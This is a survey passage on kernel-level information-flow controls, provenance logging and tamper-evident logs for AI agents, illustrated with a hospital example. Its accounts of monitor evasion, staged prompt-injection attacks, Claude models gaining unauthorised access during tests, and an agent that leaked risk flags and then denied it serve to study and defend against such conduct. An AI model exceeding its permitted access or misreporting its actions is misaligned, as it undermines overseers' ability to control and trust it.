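CamFlow, the 2015 cloud proposal, runs its checks inside the Linux kernel. Pasquier and colleagues wrote it as a module that uses Linux's security hooks, the standard points at which an added module can approve or refuse an operation. The module attaches tags to processes, files, pipes and shared memory. Whenever a process tries to use one of these objects, the module compares the process's tags with the object's. Only processes can change their own tags, so a file keeps the ones it received at creation. Applications need no changes unless they declassify or endorse data.

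The module controls only one machine, so CamFlow needs another mechanism for data sent between machines. A process with any tags cannot open a network connection itself. It has to send its messages through a trusted process, which checks a certificate listing the tags of the program at the other end. If the tags do not match, CamFlow refuses the connection. Parts of a message can also have their own labels. For example, if Ada's hospital sent an appointment to a booking service that lacked the "medical" tag, CamFlow could deliver the date and blank out the diagnosis.

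Pasquier and colleagues measured how much the module slowed down four common system calls. With 20 tags on each process, the overhead was a few percent, and they report that real labels rarely have more than five tags. Checking messages between machines added about 13% in a test designed to make the overhead visible.

CamFlow's manager program has to choose a session's tags before the session starts. An agent often discovers which files it needs as it works, so nobody can give it exactly the right tags at the beginning.

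### ActPlane

ActPlane adds labels automatically as a process reads data, so neither the agent nor the programs it runs need to handle labels. Krohn and Tromer's objection to automatic labels applies to it in principle, and Zheng and colleagues exclude side channels from their guarantees. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

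Zheng and colleagues first studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for programming agents. They found 1,361 policies, such as "never push to main directly". ActPlane can express 607 of them, or 45%. Most of the rest concern the contents of files or the way the agent reasons and writes. About 16% of all policies depend on earlier events, such as a requirement that the agent run the tests before it commits code, and 81% of projects have at least one such policy. A conventional sandbox, which gives a program a fixed list of permitted files and addresses, cannot enforce policies that depend on earlier events.

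An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation, an effect and a reason. The source can be a program, a file or a network address, and anything it influences receives its label. The operation might be writing a file, starting a program or connecting to a server. There are three effects:

- `block` refuses the operation before it happens.
- `kill` ends the process just after the operation.
- `notify` lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message.

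A rule can also have a condition on the order of actions. For example, it can block a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the code. The reason is a sentence that explains to the agent what it did wrong and how to comply.

The agent can write some of these rules itself, because it knows which command runs a particular project's tests. To stop it from weakening rules set by others, ActPlane groups processes into domains. A process started by the agent inherits every rule that applies to the agent. The agent may add rules for itself and its descendants, but kernel code rejects any addition that would remove or loosen an inherited rule. The hospital's rules are therefore protected if the hospital loads them before the agent starts. Rules the agent adds later help only if the agent is trying to comply, since a hijacked agent could write useless ones.

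### A secrets file, event by event

One of the policies in the study says that data read from `.env` must not reach the network. Programmers use files with this name for passwords and access keys. In ActPlane's language, the rule would look roughly like this:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "**" if SECRET
  because "Data read from .env must stay on this machine."
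```

Suppose a hospital technician asks an agent to find out why the appointment system is slow. The agent writes a script that collects the system's settings in a report, then runs a program that uploads the report to the software's maker. The agent has overlooked that the settings include the database password, so the upload leaks the password even though nobody attacked the agent.

| Event | What ActPlane does | What has the label SECRET |
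|---|---|---|
| The hospital loads the rule and starts the agent | Applies the rule to the agent and its descendants | `.env` |
| The agent starts the script (fork and exec) | Copies the agent's labels, which do not include SECRET | `.env` |
| The script reads `.env` | Adds the label to the script | `.env`, script |
| The script writes the report | Adds the label to the report | `.env`, script, report |
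| The script ends | Keeps the label on the report | `.env`, report |
| The agent starts the upload program (fork and exec) | Copies the agent's labels again | `.env`, report |
| The upload program reads the report | Adds the label to the program | `.env`, report, upload program |
| The upload program tries to connect | Blocks the connection and gives the agent the reason | `.env`, report, upload program |

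A check on tool calls would have examined two commands, one to run a script and one to upload a report, neither of which refers to the password. The kernel detects the problem because the label stays on the report after the script ends.

ActPlane labels whole files and processes rather than individual bytes, so it would block the upload even if the script had copied only a harmless setting from `.env` into the report.

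### The 190-trace test

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 of the 607 rules. For each rule, an agent produced five traces, which are records of realistic programming work. Two complied with the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a step hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The researchers replayed the 190 traces under each system, let the agent continue for up to five steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. A violation counted as handled only if the agent learned of it and could try to comply.

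| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The three that check tool calls caught almost none of the hidden violations, and ActPlane's advantage came mainly from those and from the scripts. ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%, when a different model was used as agent and judge.

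The result is good evidence that kernel checks catch indirect violations, but weaker evidence of how well FIDES protects data. Zheng and colleagues built the test around indirect actions, and many of the rules concern which commands an agent may run or in what order, whereas FIDES was designed to control where data goes. Its score is also low, since a system that flagged every trace could have reached 60%.

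Explanations made a large difference to the score. With them, ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, and the agent changed course in 97.7% of those cases. When the agent received only a generic refusal, ActPlane detected 75.4%, and the agent changed course in 31.4% of those cases. This comparison understates how well the version without explanations protects a secrets file, because a blocked connection keeps the password on the machine whether or not the agent understands why. Explanations matter more for instructions such as "run the tests first", where the hospital wants the agent to do something else.

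The explained version also interfered with 18 compliant traces, compared with one for the silent version. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 cases. A language model had translated all the rules from plain English, and some were too narrow and missed violations. Given evidence from the 28 violations ActPlane had failed to handle, the model revised its rules, and ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28. That figure is optimistic because the researchers tested the revised rules on the same traces used to revise them.

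ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more file operations, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.6, which is still tiny compared with the seconds a single model query takes. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

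### ContractWarden

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a narrower system than ActPlane, which was published three months earlier. Before each task, a model proposes `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress` for every file or folder on a list, and a person confirms or changes each setting. ContractWarden then holds the task's first process until the kernel has the complete list, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised.

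The `no_egress` setting does the same job as the rule for `.env`. A process may read the file but then loses network access, and so does any process that later receives data from it through a file, a pipe or another supported channel. ContractWarden checks network use when a process creates a socket (its end of a network connection), when it connects and each time it sends. The check on each send matters for programs that connect before they read files. Cui and colleagues found that ActPlane lacked this check.

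| | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The operator before the start; the agent may add stricter ones | A person, for each task |
| What a rule can depend on | Data sources, commands, addresses and the order of events | Which listed files a process has read or received data from |
| When it checks network use | On connecting | On creating a socket, connecting and sending |
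| What the agent learns from a refusal | The reason given in the rule | A standard error code |

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. ActPlane fully passed nine of the 19 and failed or only partly passed seven. Cui and colleagues caution that they derived the tests from ContractWarden's goals and ran each only once on ActPlane. Several of the differences reflect features that ActPlane never offered.

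On a physical machine, ContractWarden slowed file operations by 36% to 62% and ActPlane slowed them by 137% to 179%. In a virtual machine, the slowdowns were 12% to 13% for ContractWarden and 33% to 61% for ActPlane. These figures are consistent with ActPlane's 1.9% because the test programs did little except open and read files, so the fixed time for each check made up much of their running time. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

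ContractWarden's simplicity makes its rules easier for a person to review. But it protects only listed files, and it cannot allow some destinations while blocking others. If the hospital set Bob's record to `no_egress`, a program that had read the record could not send it even to Bob. Cui and colleagues also did not study how well people choose the settings.

### What system calls don't show

ActPlane can distinguish between network addresses but not between email recipients, so it does not solve Ada's original problem. An email to Chen and an email to Bob both leave the agent's computer over an encrypted connection to the hospital's mail server, and the kernel receives the same system calls for both. FIDES can tell them apart because it can read the recipient from the tool call and compare it with the record's reader set. CamFlow could do so only if the mail software labelled each mailbox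 and enforced those labels itself.

ActPlane also has too few labels for a hospital to write a separate rule for each patient. It stores an object's labels as 64 bits, one per label, so it can distinguish at most 64 labels at a time. A hospital could use one label for all patient records, but then it could not express the rule that Bob may read only his own records.

The same system call can also be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the computer's list of scheduled tasks, which may be what the user wanted or part of an attack. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico's (2026) proposed standard for checking agents' actions, compares several places to put the checks. It rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass, but notes that the kernel has no access to the user's request or the earlier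 conversation.

A second ActPlane experiment shows the effect of this gap. Zheng and colleagues ran 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt an agent into unsafe actions. A language model wrote each task's rules from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside a separate service such as a database, where the system calls looked ordinary or happened where ActPlane could not monitor them. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

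AgentLoupe tries to supply the missing context. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption, labels each exchange with a number, and has the kernel carry that label through processes, files and connections. An investigator can trace a later action back to the exchange that led to it. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three programming tasks. It only observes, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often its labels spread too far or get lost. The labels would also be unsafe as a confidentiality rule, because each new prompt gets a new number that only links to the old one, even though the model may still have Bob's record in its context.

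*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) delays ambiguous actions. It runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and examines everything that enters or leaves the machine, including the contents of web requests. Written rules settle the clear cases. KAIROS holds back the unclear actions while the agent keeps working, and a language model or a person later decides whether to allow each one, based on the user's task and what the agent did next. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. With a strict version that refused every unclear action, it completed 42.7%.

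KAIROS guarantees that everything leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor releases only what it should. Hempel and colleagues say that a monitor at the boundary cannot follow a value if the agent deliberately changes the value's form. Labels on whole processes avoid this weakness because they apply to everything a process writes, in whatever form, but they restrict too much.

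### Where the model runs

Over-tainting is most severe in the process that runs the model. If the hospital runs its own model, one process may answer questions about hundreds of patients. A kernel that tracks whole processes adds every prompt's label to that process, so every answer soon carries the restrictions of every patient's record. FIDES joins the labels within one conversation, but here the join covers all the hospital's conversations. The model software may keep the conversations separate in memory, but the kernel cannot detect this. *Laminar*, which combines kernel labels with labels inside programs, was designed to address this weakness.

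Asbestos had the same problem with web servers, and similar remedies could work here. The hospital could run a separate model process for each patient or audience, which requires more memory. It could also adapt a technique from CamFlow, which saves a process's state before the first request and restores its memory and labels after each one. For a model, the reset would also have to clear GPU memory, and it is hard to verify that this has happened.

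If a provider runs the model elsewhere, the kernel on the agent's computer can detect only an encrypted connection to that provider. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox for code that agents run, Wang and Zheng (2026) point out that a list of permitted addresses is necessary but not sufficient, because one address can serve several purposes. A flow rule has an even more basic problem, because each model query contains the whole conversation. Once the agent has read Bob's record, the next query sends the record to the provider. Forbidding this stops the agent from working, but making an exception for the provider lets the record leave the hospital with every query.

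The earlier systems would not make that exception by default. Flume treats every remote machine as unlabelled, so a process with Bob's tag could not contact the provider. CamFlow would allow the connection only if the provider's software could prove that it held the tag. KAIROS treats the connection as part of the agent and assumes the provider does not work with the attacker. A hospital that uses a remote model must therefore decide in advance to let the provider read Bob's record. That decision is a declassification, and the kernel can only stop the data from going to any other address.

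### Clearing labels with a fresh process

Zheng and colleagues' remedy for over-tainting seems to conflict with their own rules. They say that ActPlane's labels only accumulate and that a new process inherits its parent's labels, but also that an agent with too many labels can start a fresh process to clear the inherited ones. If any labelled process could do this, the secrets rule would offer little protection, because the parent could pass data to a new process that lacked the label.

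The two statements are consistent if the remedy covers only labels from the agent's own rules. ActPlane lets whoever wrote a rule clear its labels but forbids the agent from clearing labels inherited from a higher authority. In that case, the secrets rule remains secure, but the remedy doesn't help with the labels that matter most to the hospital. The experiments don't show whether this interpretation is right, since none of the 607 translated rules removes a label and the tasks were too short for many labels to build up.

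ContractWarden has no such remedy. A process keeps its restriction even after it starts a different program or the rule is deleted. Cui and colleagues accept that this causes false alarms, and they leave declassification to a trusted mechanism that they have not built.

A fresh process is safe if a trusted program without the label starts it and passes it nothing from the labelled process. For Ada's agent, this is the same as starting a new conversation. The agent could then send Chen the meeting reminder, but it would have no information from the earlier conversation. If Ada wants it to use a result from that conversation, a small trusted program like HiStar's wrapper has to release the result first.

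## Recording and querying where data went

A kernel that checks each movement of data can also log it. Blocking only helps with movements that someone thought to forbid in advance, while a log lets the hospital answer questions nobody anticipated, such as where Bob's medical record went last Tuesday.

### What each log entry needs

An ordinary log might show that the agent opened Bob's record at 10:02 and that Chen received an email at 10:40, but not whether any information from the record went into the email. To answer Bob, the hospital needs an entry for every attempted movement of data, with at least these fields.

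| Field | Example | What it lets an investigator determine |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Bob's record, version 12 | Whether the record already held a particular test result |
| Process | The agent, process 4121 on machine 7 | Which program moved the data |
| Operation and time | Read, 10:02:14 | Whether the agent read the record before it wrote to Chen |
| Labels | Readers {Bob, Ada}, trusted | Which restrictions applied to the data |
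| Decision | Allowed, under version 3 of the policy | Whether the system applied the rule correctly |
| Cause | Model query 5, tool call to open a record | Which step of the agent's work led to the event |

The entry needs the labels in force at the time, because Bob may since have changed who can read his record. Linux also reuses process numbers, so a number identifies a process only together with the machine and the time.

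*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* describes a 2017 version of CamFlow in which the entry for a write identifies the process, file, machine, time and position in the file. The entry has no field for a model query because CamFlow predates the kind of AI agents this report covers.

The 2017 version also differs from the original proposal in that it does not record operations refused by Linux's other security modules, because it runs after them. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, agree that a graph of where data went should contain only events that happened, but note that blocked attempts reveal what an attacker tried to do. The hospital can log the refusals and leave them out when it traces data.

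### CamFlow's provenance graph

CamFlow arranges its entries as a provenance graph, where nodes are data items and processes, and edges show what each process read or wrote. It records events at Linux's security hooks, which cover files, pipes and certain other shared objects. Outgoing network packets have no such hook, so CamFlow uses Linux's packet-filtering system to record them. The sending and receiving machines can usually match a packet by its addresses and sequence number, so the graph can continue across machines.

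Suppose the hospital records flows without blocking them, and Ada's agent runs as a single process. The agent first reads the referral letter and emails Chen to confirm that it arrived. It then reads Bob's record and saves a note, which the hospital's indexing program adds to a search index. Finally, it reads the web page and sends Chen a reminder about Thursday's meeting. In the graph below, arrows show the direction the data moved, and time runs downwards. The graph leaves out Ada's messages and the model to save space.

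```
letter ----> agent v1 ----> email 1 to Chen
                |
                v
record ----> agent v2 ----> note ----> indexer ----> search index
                |
                v
web page --> agent v3 ----> email 2 to Chen
```

The agent appears three times because CamFlow starts a new version of a process or file whenever data enters it. If the graph had a single point for the agent, a path would lead from Bob's record to email 1, which the agent sent before it opened the record. Versions also prevent loops, because every arrow leads from an earlier state to a later one. Without versions, if the agent later reread its own note, arrows would run both ways between the agent and the note, and an investigator could not tell which came first.

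### Forward and backward queries

A forward query follows the arrows from a starting point and collects everything it reaches. A backward query follows them in reverse.

| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What could contain Bob's data? | Forward from the record | Agent v2 and v3, the note, the indexer, the search index, email 2 |
| What could have shaped email 2? | Backward from email 2 | Agent v1, v2 and v3, the letter, the record, the web page |

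The forward query gives the hospital a list of places to check for Bob's data. It also rules out email 1, because no path leads there from the record. The backward query is useful when the investigation starts with a suspicious email. It shows that a line planted in the web page could have affected email 2, but nothing in the search index could have, because the agent never read from the index.

But email 2 was only a meeting reminder and contained nothing from Bob's record. The graph would look the same if the email had listed his test results.

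### Why the answer is an upper bound

The kernel can record that a process read a file and later wrote an email, but not what happened to the data in between. CamFlow therefore treats everything a process writes as depending on everything it has read so far. The kernel also can't observe each use of memory that two programs share, so CamFlow treats any data that enters or leaves one of the programs as also entering or leaving the shared memory.

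False dependencies build up quickly in a process that runs for a long time. Suppose one agent process handles 100 patients in turn, reading one record and sending one email for each. The first email appears to depend on one record, the second on two, and the last on all 100. The graph reports

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

dependencies, although only 100 may be real. If Bob was the first patient that day, a forward query from his record returns all 100 emails.

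The result is still useful because it errs toward reporting too many dependencies. If the log is complete, the reported dependencies include all the real ones, except those created through covert channels. The hospital can then tell Bob with some confidence that his data did not reach any place missing from the results, but it can't confirm that his data reached the places listed.

CamFlow lets applications add finer detail and attaches it to the matching version of the process. For example, a web server can send its log lines to CamFlow, which then shows which request a network message belonged to. An agent framework could likewise report which conversation each document entered. If every patient had a separate conversation, this would reduce the 5,050 dependencies to 100. It wouldn't reduce the dependencies within a conversation, where the model may draw on anything it has been given.

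This detail is only as reliable as the framework that supplies it, which could report the wrong conversation if it is faulty or hijacked. The kernel's entries don't depend on the framework. A cautious investigator would therefore use the finer graph to decide which emails to read first, and the kernel's graph to rule emails out.

### Selective capture

A complete record of a busy machine can grow larger than the data it describes. A single download of Google's home page produced 12.45 kilobytes of entries in CamFlow. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced this by 20%, to 9.98 kilobytes.

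Operators can save far more by recording only what matters to them. They can set CamFlow to track one file and everything that later receives data from it, or to ignore certain programs. Each choice limits which questions they can answer from the log. If the hospital tracked only Bob's record and whatever received data from it, the forward query would still work. But CamFlow would start recording the agent only when the agent opened the record, so a backward query from email 2 would not show that the agent had read the letter earlier. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* explains that confidentiality questions need every flow from an object, while integrity questions need every flow to it. If the hospital set CamFlow to ignore its backup program, the forward query would also miss any copies of Bob's record that the program made.

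### Cost and lost entries

In the 2017 tests, recording everything made compiling the Linux kernel take 2% longer and slowed a simulated mail server by 11%. The largest slowdown in any whole-program test was 22%, for one type of database request. Some individual system calls slowed down more. For example, looking up a file's details took twice as long, though still less than a microsecond.

Houssel and colleagues retested CamFlow and other tools with more demanding work, such as opening 50,000 network connections or writing 50,000 files. They knew how many events of a certain kind each test should produce, so they could estimate how many entries each tool lost. CamFlow added 55% to processor time in the network test and 45% in the file test, and it lost 95% to 96% of its entries in both. It lost none in a third test, which started 50,000 programs one after another. The other three tools that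 build graphs also lost most of their entries in most tests. eAudit lost nothing and added 5.9% to processor time in the network test and 12% in the file test, but it only produces a stream of events, which other software has to turn into a graph.

These losses undermine the upper bound. If CamFlow drops the entry that shows the agent reading Bob's record, the forward query finds no path to any email, just as it would if the record had never moved. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably produce events more slowly than these tests did, so CamFlow might drop fewer of them. But before the hospital can tell Bob that his data did not reach Chen, it needs a system that counts and reports the entries it drops. CamFlow is also a poor choice for a new installation, because it depends on a modified kernel and, according to Houssel and colleagues, nobody maintains it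 any more.

An attacker can also falsify an entry as the system records it. Many tools read a file's name when a program makes a system call, but the program can replace the name before the kernel acts on it. The log then shows a harmless file when the program opened Bob's record. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in a recent version of Linux take at least one argument that a program could change in this way. CamFlow resists this attack better because it uses Linux's security hooks, which run after the kernel has copied the name.

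### Linking system events to the agent's steps

A provenance graph can show that a script sent a file to an outside address without showing which request led the agent to write the script. AgentLoupe adds this link by numbering each exchange with the model and passing the number on to processes and files. Bao and colleagues tested it on two staged attacks.

In the first attack, someone asked the agent to set up an hourly task. The agent wrote a script and added it to the computer's schedule. An hour later, the scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection that would let an attacker type commands. The agent had not started the scheduler, so a tool that follows only the agent's processes would have missed the connection. AgentLoupe traced it back to the original request because the script's file still carried the number of the exchange that had produced it. The trace had 165 log entries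 and covered five exchanges with the model.

The second attack spanned two sessions. In the first session, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that programming agents read when they start. In the second, another agent read the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe traced the command back to the session in which the instruction was written. It could similarly help the hospital trace an email sent on Friday back to a note the agent saved on Monday.

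These results show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that this earlier tool would miss both links, but they had not yet run the two tools side by side on such attacks. An investigator also has to follow the links between the numbers that AgentLoupe gives to successive prompts. If the agent read Bob's record while handling one prompt and emailed Chen while handling the next, a search for only the second prompt's number would not return the record.

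Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a simpler tool that follows the agent's influence through processes and files. It applies four rules:

1. A process that the agent starts receives the agent's mark.
2. A marked process marks any file it writes.
3. A marked file marks any process that reads it.
4. When a marked process ends, it marks the process that started it.

The last rule tracks short-lived helper programs, whose results may matter to the program that started them. It can also create false links, because that program may never use those results.

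In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program later read the file. The agent framework's own trace did not include that read. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. The researchers designed the chain around the four rules, so the result shows that the software follows its rules reliably, but not that the rules capture everything a real agent does.

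| | CamFlow (2017) | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows data through files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records network connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links events to exchanges with the model | No | Yes | No |
| Largest slowdown in tests of whole programs | 22% in 2017, 55% in 2026 | 8% | 3.5% |

The slowdowns were measured in different tests, so they can't be used to rank the tools. For Bob's question, Agent-Warden's main weakness is that it doesn't record network connections, so it could find the agent's note and the search index but not the email to Chen. It also keeps its marks in working memory and loses them when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks with the files instead, which would make the tool slower.

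### What agent traces leave out

The provenance of a document shows where its contents may have come from. Decision provenance is the history of a choice, such as the agent's choice to write to Chen at all. It is harder to record because much of it never appears as an event.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. It points out that a plain log can show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. The paper distinguishes several kinds of link between a document and an action, each of which needs different evidence.

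| Link | Example | How an investigator can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The agent opened Bob's record | Read the log |
| Influence | Without the record, the agent would not have written to Chen | Run the task again without the record, or track information flow |
| Support | The record justifies what the email states | Compare the two texts |
| Stated reason | The agent wrote that it relied on the record | Read the agent's own account |

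More detailed logging can't show whether the data an agent used influenced its output. Even a log of every word the model produced would not show what it would have written without Bob's record. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who need auditable agents to log each step, and to spend the rest of their budget on ways to rerun tasks and on people who judge whether documents support the agent's claims. Rerunning has the limits described earlier. For example, it can miss one document's influence when another contains the same diagnosis. It also requires the hospital to keep the exact conversation, the tool results and the model version.

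A source can influence an email without supporting anything the email says. This would happen if a line planted in the web page made the agent write to Chen. An auditor who checked only whether Bob's documents supported the email's contents could miss the attack.

Existing tests provide little evidence of how well any system records all of this. None of the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued checks a complete chain from the documents an agent read, through its tools and memory, to its answer and its effects on other systems.

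### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Wang and colleagues classify this text as the agent's own report, which is the weakest kind of evidence for a link, so it does little to fill the gap. The text doesn't measure the computation behind the model's answer, and a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a saved note it never mentions. In the Singapore and Korea evaluation described earlier, an agent told a customer about internal risk flags and then reported that it had not.

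Written reasoning can still provide evidence that data reached the model. If it quotes a test result that appears only in Bob's record, the record's contents almost certainly reached the model, but the quotation doesn't show that they affected the decision to write to Chen. The absence of a quotation doesn't rule out either, since the model can use the record without mentioning it. An investigator can use the reasoning to find leads to check by rerunning the task, but shouldn't clear an email because the reasoning never mentions Bob.

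### The log as sensitive data

A log detailed enough to explain the agent's decisions contains much of what the hospital wants to protect. Wang and colleagues say a trace may include confidential documents, passwords, tool results and saved memories. AgentLoupe stores prompts and answers as readable text, so its database would include whatever the agent had sent to the model from Bob's record. AgentLoupe also sends each trace to a language model for a risk assessment. If another company ran that model, the audit would send Bob's data outside the hospital.

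Leaving out the text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the list of documents the agent opened can reveal something about Bob's health. Such entries need labels at least as restrictive as those on the objects they describe.

Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting traces and deleting them after a set period. But rerunning a decision requires the full conversation, so deleting traces limits later investigations. The hospital could keep identifiers and labels for several years, and the full text for a shorter time under a stricter label. After deleting the text, it could still trace where Bob's data might have gone, but it could no longer test what had influenced the agent by rerunning its decisions.

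### Logs that nobody examines

A log can also hold clear evidence of a problem for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

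Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic didn't find that case until August, more than six months later, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

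Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

The first search failed because it depended on knowing which tests had internet access. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a supposedly isolated test contacted a public address could have worked without that information on the day of the incident. The auditing program in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* does this kind of monitoring continuously, using about 5% of the processor and a few hundred megabytes of memory. The system also keeps the full record, so investigators can look for the cause of an alarm.

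Anthropic has since removed one source of the problem by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Southern's October report also describes Claude submitting real online forms and working around website restrictions during tests and internal use.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

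Whether the rules would cover Ada's agent depends on what the hospital uses it for. The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how a system operates, but it doesn't require labels or a record of every data flow. A hospital could therefore comply and still be unable to tell Bob where his record went. The minimum retention period is also short compared with the time it can take to discover a problem. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident before anyone found it.

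## Proof for someone who does not run the system

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a hospital to make its logs hard to alter. The hospital could keep every entry for six months, then delete the one that shows its agent emailing Chen and give Bob the rest. Bob needs evidence that he, or a regulator acting for him, can check without trusting the hospital.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, or hash, often 32 bytes long. The same data always has the same hash, and the function's designers intend that nobody can find two different inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. With H as the hash function, a log of three events might look like this:

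| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opened the referral letter | none |
| 2 | The agent opened Bob's record | H(entry 1) |
| 3 | The agent emailed Chen | H(entry 2) |

If the hospital changes entry 2 to say that the agent opened the staff rota, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 3. An auditor who recomputes the hashes in order will find the mismatch. Even an extra space changes a hash, so each log entry has to follow a fixed format.

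The chain doesn't protect entry 3, since no later entry contains its hash. The hospital can replace "emailed Chen" with "emailed Ada" and nothing will look wrong. It can also change entry 2 and then put that entry's new hash in entry 3. Anyone who controls the whole log can alter any entry and recompute the hashes in all later entries.

The hospital can't do this undetected if Bob, or someone he trusts, already has a copy of H(entry 3), because the altered log would end in a different hash. A copy that the operator can't change is called an anchor. One 32-byte anchor protects the entry it was taken from and all earlier ones, but not later entries.

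### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain against an anchor, Bob would need every later entry up to the anchor, and most of those concern other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
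         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, and h12 is H(h1, h2). Suppose Bob has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check entry 3. The hospital gives him the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. He computes h3 from the entry, then h34, h1234 and the root. If his root matches the trusted copy, entry 3 was in the log when someone anchored the root. Bob doesn't have to see any other patient's entry.

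Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured this in PunkGo, a logging system for agents that run on people's own computers.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
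| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |

At this rate, a million entries would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. PunkGo took 19 milliseconds to produce a proof at 10,000 entries, because it loads every hash before selecting the ones it needs. Loading only the needed hashes would avoid that delay.

A similarly short proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, in the same order. A regulator who keeps yesterday's root can therefore detect changes to those entries without rereading the log.

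### Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these methods. Its software chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and links each batch to the one before it. If M is the Merkle root of batch t, the value it publishes is

R(t) = H(M, R(t − 1))

The software publishes this value on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The researchers then altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often each version of the system detected the change. In a fork, the operator keeps two logs that start the same but end differently, perhaps one for Bob and one for the regulator.

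| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With a public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry. These tests evidently left the other hashes unchanged, but a dishonest hospital would rebuild the chain and the trees to match its changes. Only the last column protects against such a hospital.

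The complete system recorded an event in a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The researchers estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. If the agent produced one event per second, the hospital would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before publishing the batch. It could gain more time by publishing late, so someone has to watch for missing anchors.

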